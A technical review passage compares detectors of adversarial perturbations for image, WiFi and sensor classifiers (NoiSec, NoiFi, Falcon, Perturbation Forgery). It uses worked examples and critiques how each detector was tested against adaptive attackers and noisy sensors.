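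The weights are hard to estimate for large inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 values and about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 3,072 benign residuals has no inverse, so a detector cannot calculate the distance without simplifying the matrix. A builder could use the variances alone, but then (2, 2) and (2, −2) in the thermometer example would both score 8.

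### Leaving out missing values

A mask prevents false alarms from known gaps in the data. With the Mahalanobis distance, the detector must also remove the missing sensor's row and column from the covariance matrix and use a threshold set for the remaining sensors.

Leaving a missing sensor out of the score removes evidence of an attack as well as errors. Suppose an attacker produces the residual (2, −2) and then disconnects the second thermometer. The first thermometer's residual of 2 scores only 4, below the 1% threshold of 6.6 for a single sensor, although the pair would have scored 80. The detector therefore needs a separate alarm for unexpected gaps in the data.

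All three repairs compare the residual with normal sensor behaviour without measuring its effect on the classifier, so a harmless disturbance and an attack with the same statistics get the same score.

### Reading the residual with the classifier

The detector in *NoiSec* uses the protected classifier to examine the residual. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. The detector obtains the residual from a denoising autoencoder, as MagNet does.
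2. It feeds the residual to the classifier as if it were an image and reads 256 numbers, called features, from the second-to-last layer.
3. A statistical model of the features of benign residuals gives these 256 numbers an anomaly score. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold set on benign data.

The method is easiest to understand for a linear classifier, whose response to a perturbed image is the sum of its responses to the image and to the perturbation. Feeding in the perturbation alone therefore gives exactly its contribution to the score. A neural network is not linear, and its training images did not look like residuals, so the features only approximate that contribution.

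Shahriar and colleagues argue that attacks exploit patterns the classifier uses to make decisions but that look random to people. Random noise should therefore activate the features weakly, while an attack should activate some of them strongly. To check this, they compared each feature's distribution across groups of residuals. The distributions for shuffled perturbations were nearly the same as those for unperturbed images, but attacks produced different distributions for most features.

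NoiSec reads the second-to-last layer instead of the final answer, so it can detect a response too weak to change that answer. This is why it could flag many transferred attacks that failed to fool the classifier.

The choice of statistical model matters too. Using only the largest feature or the standard deviation of the features as the score worked partially, mainly for the universal perturbation and the backdoor, which had the largest L2 norms in the experiment. A mixture of ten Gaussian distributions was much better at recognising small attacks. Under white-box attack, it caught 59.2% of C&W perturbations, compared with 43.2% for a model based on the distance to the five nearest benign examples.

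NoiSec's score still depends partly on size. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If such a network adds no constants between its layers, doubling the residual doubles every feature. Real networks usually add constants, so the relationship is only approximate, but a much noisier sensor can still push benign features outside the range seen in training. Whoever builds the detector should therefore record benign residuals at several noise levels or rescale each residual before feeding it to the classifier.

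### Comparing the residual with shuffled copies

NoiFi, the detector in the WiFi paper, shuffles the residual's values and compares the classifier's response to the original residual with its responses to the shuffled copies. It does not need a model of benign features.

A four-value example shows why this can work. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is (2, −1, 3, −2). The fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.1 gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), each value with the same sign as the matching gradient value. Multiplying each pair of matching values and adding the products gives the effect on the loss, 0.8. The table shows every arrangement of the four perturbation values.

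| Arrangement | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the attack | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

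Shuffling preserves all three norms, but the average effect over the six arrangements is zero. With only four values, one arrangement has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. With thousands of values, a random shuffle almost never has such a large effect, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

Shahriar and colleagues make five shuffled copies of each residual and pass all six versions through the classifier, which returns 512 features for each. NoiFi's score is the average Euclidean distance between the features of the original residual and those of each copy. The whole process takes about 10 milliseconds per input, and the time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

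If the only feature is the effect on the loss and the copies are the other five arrangements, the attack in the example scores 0.96 and the harmless arrangement (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) scores 0.40. A threshold between these scores detects the attack, even though no norm distinguishes the two arrangements.

But if the harmless noise is three times as strong, its score rises to 1.20, above the attack's. The WiFi paper presents NoiFi as making no assumptions about benign noise, yet NoiFi's threshold comes from the scores of benign validation data. A sensor that becomes noisier after calibration could therefore cause false alarms, as it does with a norm-based detector.

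A possible correction is to divide the score by the average distance between the shuffled copies. In the example, this gives about 2.2 for the attack and 0.56 for the harmless arrangement, and neither figure changes when all the values triple. The published method does not include this correction, so anyone building a detector with it would have to test it.

NoiFi's performance also depends on the classifier. On the robot-arm dataset, its AUROC under the two iterative attacks was 1.000 with the default network. With a ResNet, it fell to 0.929 for the basic iterative method and 0.947 for projected gradient descent. On chest X-rays and spoken commands, the lowest AUROC was about 0.90.

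### When benign noise has structure

NoiFi relies on shuffling having little effect on how the classifier responds to benign noise. Many sensor faults don't meet this condition. For example, a dead row of pixels forms a line, which an image classifier may respond to strongly, but shuffling scatters it into isolated dots.

Missing data can cause a worse problem. Suppose a WiFi receiver loses some packets in the middle of a gesture, the software fills the gap with zeros, and the autoencoder correctly reconstructs the missing readings. Within the gap, the residual (the input minus the reconstruction) is then the missing piece of the gesture with its sign reversed. Because the classifier learned to respond to gestures, it may respond strongly to this piece and weakly to its shuffled copies. NoiSec could fail in the same way unless its benign training data included such gaps. A score based on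 structure therefore still needs a mask that marks the missing readings.

Shahriar and colleagues' proof that benign residuals score low assumes that these residuals contain no information about the correct class, but a reversed piece of a gesture clearly does. The proof also assumes that the classifier discards all information irrelevant to its task, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Even a perfect sensor can leave structure in the residual, because the autoencoder's own errors tend to follow edges and fine textures.

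NoiFi's AUROC stayed at 0.979 or higher in tests with impulse and burst noise, but neither kind of noise resembles a silent WiFi station or a camera's fixed pattern, so the tests do not show how well NoiFi handles those. The impulses were at random positions, so shuffling them produces more noise of the same kind. The bursts were small patches of random values with no larger shape.

A builder who knows the typical faults can shuffle in a way that preserves them. For faults that fill whole rows, the detector could swap complete rows, so a stripe remains a stripe in every copy. This might also preserve more of an attack's structure, so the builder would have to measure recall again.

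Shuffling also fails to detect a perturbation that adds the same amount to every value, since every shuffled copy is identical to the original and the score is zero. This is useful when the cause is a change in exposure, but it also means that NoiFi can't detect an attack that fools the classifier by brightening the whole picture.

### An attacker who knows about the shuffling

To test NoiFi against an adaptive attacker, Shahriar and colleagues modified projected gradient descent to maximise

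classifier's loss − w · expected NoiFi score

where w sets how much the attacker cares about stealth. They varied w from 0 to 100 and the L-infinity limit from 0.05 to 0.15. The shuffling is random, so a single gradient would prepare the attack for only one set of copies. The attacker therefore averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each of 100 steps. For each input, the attacker produced ten candidates and kept the one that fooled the classifier with the lowest anomaly score.

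As w increased, the attack fooled the classifier less often at every limit, while NoiFi's AUROC stayed close to 1. This is good evidence that the attacker faces a trade-off. A perturbation that resembles its own shuffled copies has lost much of the alignment that makes it effective.

However, the attack's objective uses the true perturbation, while NoiFi shuffles the autoencoder's residual. The two differ by the autoencoder's error, which changes with the input, so the attacker did not optimise the score that NoiFi computes. An attacker who includes the autoencoder in the gradient calculation, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet, might find a perturbation whose residual looks harmless even though the perturbation does not.

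The detector's own designers ran this test, using only the human-activity dataset. They excluded attacks that work without gradients, arguing that these are too slow for live WiFi sensing. Projected gradient descent took 80 milliseconds, while the gradient-free Square attack took 242 milliseconds and 2,500 queries. HopSkipJump, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels, took 37 seconds. But the paper's threat model also includes an attacker who alters stored recordings and so has time to run slower attacks. An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation in advance also has time.

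Even the smallest limit in the test allowed large perturbations. Changing all 45,000 readings by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 10.6, the same as the noise used to train the autoencoder. The results also include only AUROC, not recall at a low false positive rate, so they do not show how many attacks an operator would catch at an acceptable number of false alarms.

### Detectors that don't score the residual

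*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents Falcon, a detector that scales up the residual and adds it back to the input. A neural network chooses the scaling factor. Falcon raises an alarm if the addition changes the classifier's answer or confidence too much. Unlike NoiSec and NoiFi, it doesn't need the classifier's internal features, so a third party can use it to protect a commercial service. It needs only two queries per input.

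The method works because many attacks stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. Added noise often moves such an image back across the boundary, but it rarely does so for an image further past it. The detector can catch very small attacks, but a larger perturbation may evade it. Noise changes the predicted class of clean images near the boundary just as easily, so these images can cause false alarms.

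Shen and colleagues report recall between 85% and 94% on CIFAR-10 for ten attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, at a false positive rate of 5%. In a system that makes 864,000 decisions a day, that rate would produce 43,200 false alarms a day. On six commercial image services, Falcon caught 78% to 96% of attacks in a test that included 100 clean images.

On ImageNet, Falcon's recall fell from 93.1% under ordinary projected gradient descent to 60.5% under a version that also minimised a detection loss. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that Falcon maintains its accuracy against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. Shen and colleagues also used Orthogonal-PGD, a method for breaking detectors. It is designed to make progress on either fooling the classifier or evading the detector without undoing progress on the other, whereas NoiFi's attacker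 added the two goals together. At the same 5% false positive rate, Orthogonal-PGD left Falcon with a recall of about 64% and MagNet with about 1%, so it would be a useful further test for NoiFi.

Falcon still depends partly on the norm. The training objective for its scaling network combines the reciprocal of the scaling factor with the distance that the added noise moves the input. That distance depends only on the scaling factor and the residual's L2 norm. If the network minimises this objective, a larger residual always leads to more added noise. A noisy sensor could therefore make Falcon disturb a benign image enough to change the classifier's answer.

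In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues run the fast gradient sign method on ordinary images, fit a Gaussian distribution to 1,000 of the resulting perturbations, and repeatedly alter that distribution at random. They draw artificial attack noise from the altered distributions and add it to image regions that contain edges or prominent objects. A neural network then learns to distinguish the noisy images from untouched ones without using a residual.

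This trains the detector to recognize attacks it has never seen. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, its AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.994 for eight attacks with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker also targeted the detector, the AUROC was between 0.902 and 0.918. Wang and colleagues needed at least 500 perturbations to estimate the distribution well. With 100, the AUROC against projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.997 to 0.828.

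The artificial noise is random and doesn't have to fool any classifier, so the network learns what attack noise typically looks like and may also flag sensor noise that looks similar. The reported tests can't rule this out because their benign images had no added noise. Falcon's tests also used benign images without added noise, so neither detector's results show how it would handle a failing sensor.

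### Small perturbations and other scores

Changing the score does not remove the noise that hides a small attack. Suppose an idealised feature extractor measures the residual along 256 fixed orthogonal directions, and the attack lies entirely in their span. The detector then has to distinguish the attack from noise in 256 values instead of 3,072. The table compares the recall of an L2 threshold on all 3,072 values with the recall of one on the 256 features, for noise with s = 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%.

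| L2 norm of the attack | Recall, all 3,072 values | Recall, 256 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 1% | about 3% |
| 0.28 | 3% | 17% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 81% |
| 0.74 | 65% | almost 100% |

The features make medium-sized attacks much easier to detect, but an attack with a norm of 0.14 still goes undetected nearly every time. The classifier's features can be more sensitive than this if they respond to only a few directions. At best, they approach the sensitivity of the known-direction test, which needs a norm of 0.23 for 99% recall at the same noise level.

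NoiSec caught at least about 97% of the white-box gradient attacks with a norm of 0.28, far more than the 17% in the table. But it was only tested on distinguishing them from shuffled perturbations of the same size, not from noise ten times as large, so the published recall can't be assumed to hold for a noisier sensor.

Perturbation size alone does not determine which attacks these detectors miss. C&W perturbations were more than twice as large as those of the gradient attacks, yet NoiSec caught far fewer of them. On the human-activity data, NoiFi had its lowest recall against the fast gradient sign method, although it caught iterative attacks with about the same norm almost every time. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the low recall to the weaker adversarial structure of one-step perturbations. The attack still fooled the classifier 72% of the time.

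The tests of Falcon and Perturbation Forgery provide little evidence about smaller perturbation limits. The lowest limit Shen and colleagues used when they varied the strength of their adaptive attacks was 8/255. Falcon's AUROC fell from 0.914 at 8/255 to 0.875 at 75/255 for one attack, and from 0.922 to 0.880 for the other. Wang and colleagues' main results for Perturbation Forgery use 4/255, about three times the change per value in NoiSec's gradient attacks. Anyone considering either detector should test it at limits down to the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, using benign inputs with the sensor's real noise and gaps.
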